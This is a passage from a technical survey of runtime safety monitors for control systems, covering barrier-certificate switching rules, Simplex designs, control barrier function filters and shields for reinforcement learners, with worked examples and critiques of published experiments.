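With higher-order predictions, checking only the end of the period can miss a drop below zero in the middle. In a two-dimensional example, a drone flies towards a spire whose tip is at height 0 and whose surface is 100x² metres lower at a horizontal distance of x metres. If y is the drone's height, a suitable certificate is h = y + 100x², with a baseline controller that climbs straight up. The drone starts 4 cm below the tip and 5 cm to the left of it, and flies right at 1 m/s. After 0.1 seconds it would be 5 cm to the right, and h would be 0.21, the same as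 at the start. A second-order prediction gives this value with an error bound of zero, so the module does not switch. But halfway through the period h is −0.04, and the drone hits the spire. The first-order rule would have switched, since its prediction minus the error bound is 0.21 − 1 − 1 = −1.79.

The proof by Damare and colleagues treats ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout the control period, but it is a lower bound only at the end. The proof therefore doesn't rule out h falling below zero and recovering within a period, though this may be implausible when the period is a few milliseconds. A designer can fix this by testing the lowest point of the predicted curve during the period instead of its end, which takes a little more computation. Their experiment on conservatism used a fourth-order prediction.

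### The microgrid test

Damare and colleagues tried their rule on a simulated microgrid, a small power network that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. An inverter feeds in power from solar panels, and its output voltage must stay within 3% of 480 volts. The advanced controller is a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 units, trained by reinforcement learning for about two hours. The baseline controller is a droop controller, a traditional design that adjusts the voltage in proportion to the power imbalance.

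The three configurations were the solar panels connected to the main grid, the panels and a diesel generator running on their own, and the same with a battery added. Their certificates are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms, respectively. The decision module applies the switching condition every 3.2 milliseconds.

To measure how early the rule switches, they used a dummy controller with constant outputs that drive the voltage up until it passes the limit of 494.4 volts. In 100 runs with random starting voltages, the module switched after an average of 127.4 steps, compared with 130.2 steps to the violation without the module. Some of the difference of 2.8 steps, or about 9 milliseconds, may be unavoidable because the baseline controller needs time to stop the rise.

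The average voltage at the switch was 492.1 volts, 2.3 volts below the limit. Damare and colleagues describe this as only 0.46% below the limit, but the rule leaves unused 16% of the 14.4 volts by which the voltage may rise above its target.

This test used only the configuration with the solar panels on the main grid, and a deliberately bad controller. That controller heads straight for the limit and never turns back, so every alarm it causes is justified, though the alarm may come too early or too late. A good controller that works close to the limit and turns back just in time is harder for a monitor to handle, and the test gives little evidence of how often the rule would interrupt one.

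The trained network caused no switches, and therefore no false alarms, in normal runs from 100 starting states. But it had learned to avoid switches, because its training included a penalty of 1,000 points for each command that met the switching condition.

A false alarm would have reduced performance only slightly here in any case. In the first configuration, the network took 67.5 milliseconds on average to bring the voltage within a volt of its target, compared with 102.3 for the baseline controller. After that, the voltage deviated from the target by an average of 0.11 volts under the network and 0.42 under the baseline.

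They also searched 100,000 starting states per configuration for ones that a small disturbance could turn into a failure, and found 8, 6 and 5. The network violated the voltage limit in all 19 cases when it ran alone and in none when the decision module was active. With only 19 cases, this result is compatible with a miss rate of almost 15%.

### Switching back

If the baseline controller kept control permanently after an alarm, a single brief disturbance would end all use of the advanced controller. Wintz and Sanfelice note that the 2017 design gives no conditions for returning to the advanced controller. Switching back too soon causes chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth.

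Damare and colleagues return control from the baseline controller when two conditions hold. First, h must be at least mη|ḣ|, so at its present rate of change it would take at least m control periods to reach zero. Second, the state must be far enough inside the box to remain admissible for m periods under any command. They treat this rule as a heuristic. A larger m makes the monitor more conservative. In the first configuration, the baseline controller kept control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 steps with m = 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

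The longer interruptions helped because the network kept training on data collected while the baseline controller was running. After this retraining, some of the dangerous starting states still caused violations with m = 2, but none did with m = 3 or 4.

They state that the rule for switching back does not affect safety. But as printed, their decision logic applies the switching condition only when the advanced controller is already in charge, so that controller's first command after it regains control is not checked. Suppose the baseline controller for the point on the line holds it still at x = 0.95, and the box runs from −2 to 2. Then ḣ is zero, both conditions for returning hold, and a command of u = 1 takes the point to 1.05. Returning control only if the new command also passes the switching condition would fix this.

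Wintz and Sanfelice prevent chattering by using separate thresholds for leaving and returning, so the system must move some distance between switches. They prove a minimum time between switches under further conditions on how fast the system can move.

A barrier certificate guarantees that the baseline controller keeps the system safe, but not that it soon brings the system back to where the advanced controller can resume. Adhikary and Dey design backup controllers that must do so by a deadline. They require a Lyapunov function to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at every step. With a fraction of 10%, for example, the function falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. To save processor time, they also design several backup controllers that run at different rates, and the system switches between them. Their method assumes a linear approximation of the system near its operating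 point.

### Approximate models and systems with several modes

The switching condition relies on a model of the system, and no model is exact. In the microgrid test, Damare and colleagues derived the certificates from a simplified MATLAB model and ran the experiments on RTDS, a more detailed power system simulator. Over 100 runs per configuration, the voltages in the two models differed by at most 0.08% in the first configuration and 0.21% in the third. The 0.08% difference is much smaller than the 0.46% margin at which the rule switched, but they did not measure the margin for the third configuration. The proof also covers only the MATLAB model.

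A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022, revised 2024), covers approximate models if the engineer knows a bound on their error. According to Stony Brook University's *Ph.D. Proposal Defense* (2023), an announcement of a talk by Amol Damare, the definition of the certificate, the method for finding it and the switching condition all have to change.

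Suppose the true speed of the point on the line may differ from the command by up to 0.1. With u = 1, the point can move 0.11 in one period, so a sound rule must switch at x = 0.89 instead of 0.9. The certificate must also hold for every possible error. At x = 1 the baseline controller steers left at speed 1, so an error of 0.1 cannot push the point past the boundary. If the error could exceed 1, it could push the point out of the safe range, and no switching rule could prevent that.

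The later version also covers hybrid systems, which the 2022 experiments avoided by keeping the battery from switching between charging and discharging. A hybrid system needs a certificate for each mode, and a change of mode must not take it from a recoverable state to an unsafe one. In Yang and colleagues' water tank example, shutting off the pump lets in one more unit of water, so a level of 9 with the pump on is recoverable only if a level of 10 with the pump off is too. The monitor has to account for any change of mode that could happen before the next check.

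Damare and colleagues prove that the extension to hybrid systems is correct and test the new rules on a complex model of a real microgrid. According to the 2025 journal version, the switches still came, on average, only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

### Noise and delay

Sensor noise requires a wider margin, as it does for the braking car. If a reading may be wrong by up to 0.02, the monitor must switch at 0.88 instead of 0.9. Damare and colleagues left noise to future work in 2022.

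A delay in the monitor or the fallback is more damaging. Suppose the baseline controller takes over one period after the module decides to switch. A point at 0.89 passes the test and moves to 0.99, where the module decides to switch, but the point reaches 1.09 before the baseline controller takes over. To stay sound, the module must predict two periods ahead and switch at 0.8.

A delay in the advanced controller does no such harm, because the proof does not depend on how that controller chooses its commands. In the microgrid test, the neural network ran on a computer off campus, and the round trip of 4.34 milliseconds exceeded the control period, so every command arrived one period late. The decision module ran inside the simulator and tested each command on arrival against the current state. Wintz and Sanfelice simulate a controller that plans a path just touching the edge of a forbidden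 disc. Small random delays in planning cause the path to enter the disc, but the system stays outside when their supervisor is switched on.

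## Checking safety at run time to reduce unnecessary switches

Engineers fix a barrier certificate's region before deploying the system, so recoverable states outside that region can cause false alarms. A monitor with more computing power can instead work out what the fallback would do from the state the system is about to enter.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mass on a damped spring. Under the fallback, its position x and velocity v follow ẋ = v and v̇ = −x − v, and both must stay between −1 and 1. A Lyapunov function proves that the fallback keeps the mass safe from any state in the ellipse 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v² ≤ 1, which covers 69% of the permitted square. At x = 0.9 and v = −0.6 the expression equals 1.26, so a monitor that relies on the ellipse raises an alarm, even though the mass is moving back towards the middle. If the monitor instead simulates the fallback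 from this state, it finds that the mass stays within both limits and reaches x = 0.27 and v = −0.56 after one second. The expression then equals 0.40, so the mass is inside the ellipse, where the fallback keeps it safe indefinitely. The alarm was therefore unnecessary.

A small proven region and a short simulation can therefore replace a much larger proven region. Simulating further ahead enlarges the set of states that pass the test, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

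### Reachable sets and late answers

One simulation is enough only if the model has no uncertainty. Otherwise the monitor needs the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given time under any sensor errors and disturbances the model allows. Tools usually compute a larger set instead, and the excess can cause false alarms, as with the box around the robot's diagonal path.

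The excess can grow quickly. Suppose the possible states fill a square, and the system's motion turns the square by 45 degrees at each step. An upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the tool replaces the set with such a box at every step, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set has made one full turn and has not grown. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) names this wrapping effect as a cause of premature switches. More flexible shapes reduce the effect but take longer to compute.

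Each check must also finish before the command takes effect. A monitor that checks every 50 milliseconds makes 72,000 checks an hour. If the average check takes 1 millisecond but one in 10,000 takes 60, about seven checks an hour finish too late, and any of them could let an unsafe command through. Soundness therefore depends on the slowest check rather than the average. The designer can treat an unfinished check as an alarm, but then every slow check of a harmless command becomes a false alarm. The fallback must also be able to take over safely when the deadline passes.

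### Proofs on demand

Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small recoverable region and enlarge it while the system runs. Before deployment, a tool follows the baseline controller from a set of starting states until no new states appear. If all the states it has found are safe, they form the initial region. For a simulated racing car, this took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

Like Yang and colleagues' decision module, the monitor checks in each control cycle that every state the advanced controller's command could lead to is in the region. This check takes about 10 milliseconds. If some states are outside, the monitor attempts a new proof. It enlarges the new states into a box, so that a successful proof also covers nearby states, and computes the set of states the baseline controller would take the box to after each cycle. The proof succeeds once the latest set lies within the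 region combined with the earlier sets. The monitor then adds the new sets to the region, and the advanced controller stays in control. If a set touches an unsafe state, or a fixed number of cycles passes without a result, the proof fails and the baseline controller takes over.

Each proof takes less than a second. Adding the newly proven states to the old region keeps the monitor sound, because from each of them the baseline controller takes the system either into the old region or around a loop of newly proven states. Checking only at the end of each cycle is enough here, because any violation stays recorded in the model.

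In a small example, a variable must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial region runs from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller tries to move the variable to 4, the proof succeeds and the region grows to include 4. When it tries to move the variable to 6, the proof fails because the baseline controller would let the variable rise past 8 from there. A repair procedure then searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, finds "down, down" and adds it to the baseline controller. After one more repair, the region extends to 8.

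The racing car has to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of touching them. Maderbacher and colleagues varied the size of the box in runs of 15,000 cycles, or 7.5 laps, that started without an initial region:

| Enlargement of the starting set | Successful extensions | Uses of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

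A proof about a large box covers more states, so the monitor needs fewer proofs. But a large box is more likely to contain a state from which the baseline controller fails, and one such state makes the proof fail. Going from the smallest box to the largest cut the number of extensions by 73% and raised fallback use from 0.8% to 1.8% of cycles. The smallest box led to only 123 switches, so more than half of the 268 switches with the largest box were probably unnecessary.

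The monitor does most of its proofs early. When a region for the centre of the track was computed in advance, the number of proofs fell after the first lap and settled at around 40 a lap. Some switches are necessary however many proofs the monitor completes. In a test with two connected water tanks, an advanced controller that kept the inflow high soon required no further proofs, but the baseline controller still had to take over repeatedly to prevent an overflow.

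A real car cannot pause for most of a second to wait for a proof, as a simulation can. For systems without enough computing power, Maderbacher and colleagues suggest switching to the baseline controller at once and finishing the proof in the background or offline. The first visit to a new state then causes a switch, and the proof can only prevent switches on later visits. In the racing test, this could have turned many of the 2,945 successful extensions into switches. Repairs take even longer than proofs. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so the researchers recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

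### Keeping the last proven plan

The Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues needs no recoverable region computed in advance, and even the baseline controller may be faulty. The decision module instead checks a complete backup plan at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a plan, which is a finite list of commands beginning with the proposed one.
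3. The module checks whether the plan is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe while it carries out the list and then repeats the last command for ever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails or the check runs out of time, the module keeps the stored plan.
5. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

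The safety theorem is as follows:

*If the module starts with a permanently safe plan and accepts only permanently safe plans, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do.*

The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at some step. The module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. After the first command runs, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, so the stored plan is also permanently safe at the next step. A check that runs out of time leaves the stored plan in place, so it can't cause a miss.

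The transparency theorem rules out false alarms under three conditions: every command from the advanced controller leaves the system recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan beginning with each command whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. The module then always accepts a plan that begins with the advanced controller's command, and carries out that command. If a check times out, the module may fail to accept a safe plan, which breaks the third condition, so slow checks can still cause false alarms.

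The module also needs a finite test for whether a plan is safe forever, and this test may be conservative. In a simulation of robots crossing a circle, each plan ends with zero acceleration, so the robots then move in straight lines. The module accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance during it and their straight paths afterwards never cross. It therefore rejects some safe plans, such as one where two robots would later pass the same point a minute apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7.

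To allow for uncertainty, Mehmood and colleagues computed reachable sets for seven robots, which together have 28 state variables. They used zonotopes, which are shapes made by stretching, turning and flattening a cube. A zonotope can turn with the set it describes, so it avoids the wrapping effect when the motion is linear. The computation took about 1.5 milliseconds when it allowed for errors in the measured positions and velocities, and about 2 milliseconds when it allowed for disturbances at every step. This leaves ample time because the robots choose a command every 300 milliseconds, but these are typical times on a laptop, not worst cases. A fixed list of commands cannot correct errors as they arise, so uncertainty accumulates over a plan and longer plans are harder to prove safe.

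In a second test, simulated F-16s flew towards the opposite side of a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The baseline controller used neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues compared Black-Box Simplex with these networks acting alone. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet for Black-Box Simplex, which let them fly much straighter paths. The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, which were not built to aim for 1,500 feet.

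Flying so close to the limit leaves little margin if the model is wrong. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. The module checked the aircraft's plans by simulating them, without allowing for wind or sensor error.

Computing time is also an obstacle for large groups. The module decides every two seconds, and the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. In two seconds, the module can simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about seven seconds for each of 15 if it handles them one after another. At 807 feet per second, the aircraft take almost two minutes to cross the 90,000-foot circle, and a plan must continue until they have been moving apart for several seconds. Large groups would need parallel processors or faster code to avoid frequent timeouts.

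### Assembling regions at run time

Jäger and colleagues do the slow reachability calculations before deployment, leaving only the choice of region to run time. Their robot must stay within 1 metre of the path it follows. Whether the fallback can bring it back depends on its distance from the path, its heading and the curvature of the path ahead. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow bands and compute a region for each, because a single region for all paths would have to allow for sharp left and right bends at once.

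They begin with an ellipse of states close to the path from which the fallback converges at any curvature. For each band, they then divide all possible states into cells and test whether the fallback takes every state in a cell into the ellipse within 3.5 seconds without breaking the 1-metre limit. If a cell fails, they split it and try again. They represent the sets in these tests as Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval and can fit curved shapes better than boxes can. The calculation takes about 100 minutes for each fallback controller.

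At run time, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and intersects the regions for the relevant curvature bands. The advanced controller keeps control if its predicted state is in that intersection. On a steady bend only a few bands are relevant, so the intersection contains more states than a region for all curvatures. The robot also has a slower and a faster fallback controller, and only one of them has to be able to recover for the advanced controller to keep control.

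Across 81,749 cycles on the real robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is 8% of the 50-millisecond control period. Slower decisions could still occur. If the cycles are independent, finding no late decision in 81,749 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one in about 27,000, or two or three an hour. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

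The soundness argument has a gap. The calculation for each band assumes that the curvature stays in that band throughout the recovery. Jäger and colleagues say that the common region also covers changes between bands. But a robot that starts in the regions for two bands may leave the second region while it recovers on a path in the first. If the path then changes to the second band, neither calculation proves that the robot is safe. The gap caused no violations in their 4,000 simulated runs on paths with random bends, where the largest deviation was 0.982 metres.

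Those runs also give some evidence on conservatism. Jäger and colleagues made the advanced controller steer the wrong way and measured how far the robot had strayed when the monitor switched. The average was 0.406 metres with only the slower fallback, 0.392 with only the faster one and 0.439 with both. Having both fallbacks therefore let the monitor switch later, after the robot had strayed 3 to 5 centimetres further. The fairest comparison is between both fallbacks and the faster one alone, because the robot's target speed was 1.5 metres per second in each case.

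The tests did not include a monitor with one fixed region for all curvatures, so they don't show how much the main idea, choosing the region at run time, reduces conservatism. Like the microgrid test, they also used a deliberately bad controller, which gives little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt a good one.

On the real robot, errors in the model mattered more than any of this. The model leaves out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting one control period ahead was enough in the simulation that matched the model, but on the robot it led to deviations of more than 5 metres in every setting. With a prediction ten periods ahead, the two-fallback version still broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a prediction 15 periods ahead kept the robot safe in all settings. The largest deviation with both fallbacks was then 0.58 metres, compared with 0.967 in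 the matching simulation, so the longer prediction gave up several times as much room as the second fallback had gained. Jäger and colleagues chose the 15-period prediction by trial, so the proof does not cover it.

The curvature estimate involves a similar compromise. Averaging over more points on the path filters out noise that can cause false alarms, but it can also underestimate a sharp bend and cause a miss.

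The robot completed three runs on an urban track with a neural network in control and a prediction 12 periods ahead. The monitor intervened about once per run for roughly a second, not counting interventions caused by jumps in the path at the start and end. The robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres.

### Filters that adjust the command

A monitor can also correct a command without handing control to another controller. A control barrier function h is a barrier certificate for a system whose command has not yet been chosen. In every state, at least one permitted command satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At each step, a filter finds the command closest to the advanced controller's that satisfies this inequality.

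For the point on a line with ẋ = u, h = 1 − x² and α(h) = ch, the filter must keep u at or below c(1 − x²)/(2x) when x is positive. If the advanced controller always proposes u = 1 and c = 1, the filter starts to slow the point at x = 0.41 and allows a speed of at most 0.11 at x = 0.9. The Taylor-based switching rule would not intervene until x = 0.9, but would then reverse the motion. With c = 20, the filter doesn't intervene until x = 0.95. The designer can therefore choose c to make corrections early and gentle or late and abrupt.

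With several actuators, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write it as

minimise ½ Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − ûᵢ)², subject to Σ aᵢuᵢ ≥ b and lower and upper limits on each uᵢ.

Here ûᵢ is the proposed command for actuator i, wᵢ is the penalty for changing it, aᵢ measures how strongly the actuator raises h, and b is the total effect needed for safety.

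The problem may have no solution, for example if the inequality requires a deceleration of 8 m/s² from a car whose brakes can provide only 6 m/s². When a general-purpose solver stops without an answer, it may be unclear whether no safe command exists or the solver failed to find one. Autenrieb and colleagues test for a solution directly. They set every actuator to the limit that raises h most, and if the total effect is still below b, no permitted command satisfies the inequality. Otherwise they increase the correction gradually, in proportion to aᵢ/wᵢ for each actuator, and hold each one fixed when it reaches its limit. With n actuators, the calculation passes at most 2n points at which an actuator reaches or leaves a limit, so the designer knows the maximum number of steps in advance.

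In 2,560 random problems, this method solved all 1,920 that had a solution and identified all 640 that did not. One of the two general solvers failed on seven solvable problems near the actuators' limits. With 32 actuators, the method's median time was 0.054 milliseconds, compared with about 0.52 for the general solvers. Autenrieb and colleagues stress that limiting the number of steps does not guarantee a time limit on real hardware, and that having a safe command now does not guarantee having one later.

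Another response is to prove in advance that a solution always exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions for this when the dynamics are linear. In one of its examples, a solution provably exists throughout the safe region for every α(h) = ch with c > 0. However, that example places no limit on the command, and such limits are a common reason why no solution exists.

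In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan keep two drones apart using a filter, reachable sets and a backup controller. At each step, they compute boxes containing all the states that the backup controller could reach within the next second. The filter adjusts the command so that at least one of these boxes stays inside a small region already proven safe. If the optimisation fails, the drones follow the backup controller. A full check usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, fast enough for the 100 checks a second in their flight test. The method evaluates the barrier function at every corner of a box, so the drones' eight variables require 256 evaluations and sixteen would require 65,536. The guarantee also assumes very small disturbances, with unexplained horizontal accelerations of at most 0.0000005 m/s², which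 a light gust would exceed.

Filters can also make the command itself chatter. With c = 20 and a check every 0.1 seconds, the point moves from 0.95 to 1.05, because the filter allows full speed at 0.95. The filter then sends it back to 0.952, it returns to 1.05, and the cycle keeps repeating, so the point is outside the safe range at every other check. With a check every 0.01 seconds, it settles at the boundary without crossing it. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) reports the same dependence on the time step in a filter for controllers that learn about the system as they run. An alternative design in the paper avoids the chatter by applying the filter to a reference model that the real system follows.

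*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) traces some chattering to states where the command has no immediate effect on h. Suppose a vehicle has position p, velocity v and acceleration u, and h = 1 − p² − 2v². Then ḣ = −2pv − 4vu, so u has no effect on ḣ when v = 0. If the vehicle stands still at the edge of the safe region, the filter allows full acceleration outwards. Once the vehicle is moving, the filter intervenes and pushes it back, and this can repeat many times a second.

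Their remedy uses two barrier functions that lose their effect at different vehicle speeds, so at least one always restricts the command. In a simulation with 10,000 checks a second, the vehicle left the safe region and chattered with one function, but did neither with both. At 100 checks a second, their guarantee no longer holds because the safety margin it requires leaves no permitted command. When they dropped the margin, the simulated vehicle behaved much as before.

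Sensor noise can cause chattering, which can wear out gearboxes and overheat motors. In tests in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), a safety margin kept the system safe in every run but did not reduce the chattering. Smoothing the sensor readings before they reached the filter stopped the chattering, but it also removed the command from the safety inequality, and every run ended in a violation. The paper's method builds the smoothing into the barrier function, so the filter keeps its influence over the system.

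### Costs and assumptions compared

The times below come from different tasks and computers, so they indicate scale and do not rank the designs.

| Design | Work before deployment | Time per check | Conservatism | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs on demand, Maderbacher and colleagues | About 20 minutes for the racing car | About 10 ms, plus up to 1 s for a new proof | Fallback used in 0.8% to 1.8% of cycles | Accurate model; proofs finish in time |
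| Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues | An initial safe plan and a test for permanent safety | 1.5 to 2 ms for seven robots | 100 feet more than required with four aircraft | Accurate model; baseline controller that often finds safe plans, to limit false alarms |
| Regions assembled at run time, Jäger and colleagues | About 100 minutes per fallback controller | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at worst | Average switch at 0.44 m of a permitted 1 m in simulation | Correct curvature estimate; accurate model, or a longer prediction chosen by trial |
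| Optimisation-based filter, Autenrieb and colleagues | Finding a control barrier function | 0.054 ms (median) with 32 actuators | Depends on the choice of α | A safe command exists at every step; checks are frequent enough |
| Filter with reachable sets, Llanes and colleagues | A backup controller and a small proven region | Usually 2.5 to 3 ms for two drones | Depends on how tightly the boxes fit | Disturbances stay within very small bounds |

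## Shields that block unsafe actions

The monitors described so far hand control to a backup or adjust a command that can take any value in a range. Many decision-makers instead choose from a short list of actions, such as turning left, turning right or going straight. Engineers can then work out in advance which actions are safe in each state and store the answers in a table. A shield is a monitor that uses the table to remove unsafe actions from the list.

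In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a learner normally has to crash to learn that crashing is bad. With a shield, it can explore without ever crashing, provided the shield's model of the environment is right.

### Solving a game against the environment

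To compute a shield, engineers treat safety as a game. The system chooses an action, and the environment responds with any outcome the model allows. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The solution takes four steps:

1. List all the states that are not unsafe.
2. Delete each state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing more.
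4. In each remaining state, allow exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

Suppose the braking car drives on a road divided into squares, at a speed of 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes its speed by at most one, and then it moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if the gap to the obstacle falls to zero.

The first pass deletes speed 3 with a gap of 1 or 2, and speed 2 with a gap of 1, because the car would crash even if it braked. The second pass deletes speed 3 with a gap of 3, because braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 1, which the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes nothing. The car therefore needs a gap of at least 2 at speed 2 and at least 4 at speed 3. At speed 2 with a gap of 4, the shield allows braking and holding but blocks acceleration, which would leave the car at speed 3 with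 a gap of 1.

The shield is sound because every remaining state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to a remaining state. It needs no separate backup controller, since any allowed action can serve as the fallback.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could cause a failure no matter what the learner did afterwards. The shield can still block safe actions, because the real environment may not behave in the way that causes the failure.

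One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. With 94 litres in the tank, an inflow of 1.5 litres a second and an outflow of 0.5, the level would rise only to 97 in three seconds, so blocking the valve would be a false alarm.

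The rule about the valve depends on the past, so the state has to include how recently the valve moved. The resulting game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

The guarantee ends if the environment does something the model excludes, such as when a leak drains the tank. The construction counts such a case as a win for the system, so the shield allows every action from then on. A designer could make the shield raise an alarm instead.

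### What a shield does to the learner

A shield can either limit the learner to safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works with a finished controller that was not designed for use with a shield. But a learner whose unsafe choices never take effect may keep making them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded learners collected at least as much reward as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. A simulated car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. The car's shield took two seconds to compute because its model tracked only which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall.

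How training handles blocked actions also affects how well the learner does. In one maze, the learner submitted a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The learner found the best route only when it submitted three actions and received no penalty for the blocked ones; otherwise it settled on a worse route.

### Where the cost goes

At run time, the shield only has to find the current state in its table and read off the allowed actions. The expensive parts are storing the table and computing it beforehand. If a state variable is continuous, the designer divides its range into cells. With 10 cells per variable, 5 actions and one bit per action, the costs grow as follows, assuming the computer can check ten million actions a second:

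| State variables | Cells | Size of table | Time for one pass of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 6 kB | 0.005 seconds |
| 8 | 100 million | 63 MB | 50 seconds |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 625 GB | 5.8 days |

Solving the game may take many passes over the table. Mehmood and colleagues simulated seven robots with 28 variables in total, for which the table would have 10²⁸ cells. Their Black-Box Simplex design avoids this by checking a single plan at a time.

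Coarser cells make the table smaller. With 5 cells per variable instead of 10, a table for 12 variables shrinks by a factor of 4,096, to about 150 MB. The shield remains sound if it allows an action only when the action is safe from every state in the cell. But it then blocks the action throughout the cell even if the action is unsafe from only one state there.

In the car example, the designer can group the gaps into cells of two or four squares. The smallest gap at which the shield lets the car travel then rises:

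| Speed | Cells of 1 square | Cells of 2 squares | Cells of 4 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

With cells of four squares, the table is a quarter of its original size, but at speed 3 the car needs more than twice the gap. The error grows from one speed to the next because whenever the car might enter part of a cell, the calculation assumes it could be anywhere in that cell.

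This can leave no usable shield. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance, so it never hits the obstacle if it starts outside it. On a grid of 16 square cells, some states in each cell lead into a cell already removed from the list of safe cells, and after a few passes no safe cells are left.

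### Smaller tables

The designer can solve the problem with the circling point by changing the coordinates to an angle and a distance from the centre, because that distance never changes. Cells that cover a range of distances then fit both the obstacle and the motion, so no cell outside the obstacle needs to be deleted.

Brorholt and colleagues tried the same idea on three simulated tasks. A satellite has to reach targets while avoiding obstacles, a player has to keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible, and a cart has to balance a pole. For the ball, they replaced height with total energy, which stays constant in flight.

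| Task | Cells | Time to compute | Nodes after conversion to a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 s → 10 s | 4,913 → 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s | 940 → 49 |
| Cart and pole | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s | 99 → 32 |

The grids were chosen to make the original and transformed shields look similar, but the two shields do not allow exactly the same actions. For the satellite, this difference affected the reward. A learner scored 1.12 on average with no shield, 0.79 with the original shield, and 1.50 with the transformed shield. The original shield unnecessarily blocked a large area around the central obstacle, which may explain its low score. These are single figures without error margins, so chance may account for part of the difference.

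The decision trees in the last column are a second way to save memory. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the speed is below 3, and stores a set of allowed actions at the end of each path. It saves space when many neighbouring cells allow the same actions. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that merges such cells into larger boxes. On a finer grid for the bouncing ball, the tool reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes in 53 seconds, though half of those cells were easy to merge because they describe a ball that has already stopped. For a circuit that raises the voltage of a power supply, it reduced 136,800 cells to 571 boxes in 21 seconds. The merged shield allows the same actions as the original in every state, so merging affects neither soundness nor conservatism.

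A designer can shrink a compressed shield further by letting it block some actions that the original allowed. The shield stays sound as long as every remaining state has at least one allowed action, but it may become unsound if it allows even one action that the original blocked. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) presents decision trees that can differ from the original strategy while keeping its safety guarantee, so the designer can accept worse performance in exchange for a smaller tree.

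A proof can also add a lot of computation, as the ball example shows. To fill in the table, the designer has to know which cells each action could lead to. A calculation guaranteed to find all of them took 41 hours, while simulating a sample of states from each cell took 19 minutes. The sample may miss a dangerous outcome, in which case the shield could allow an unsafe action.

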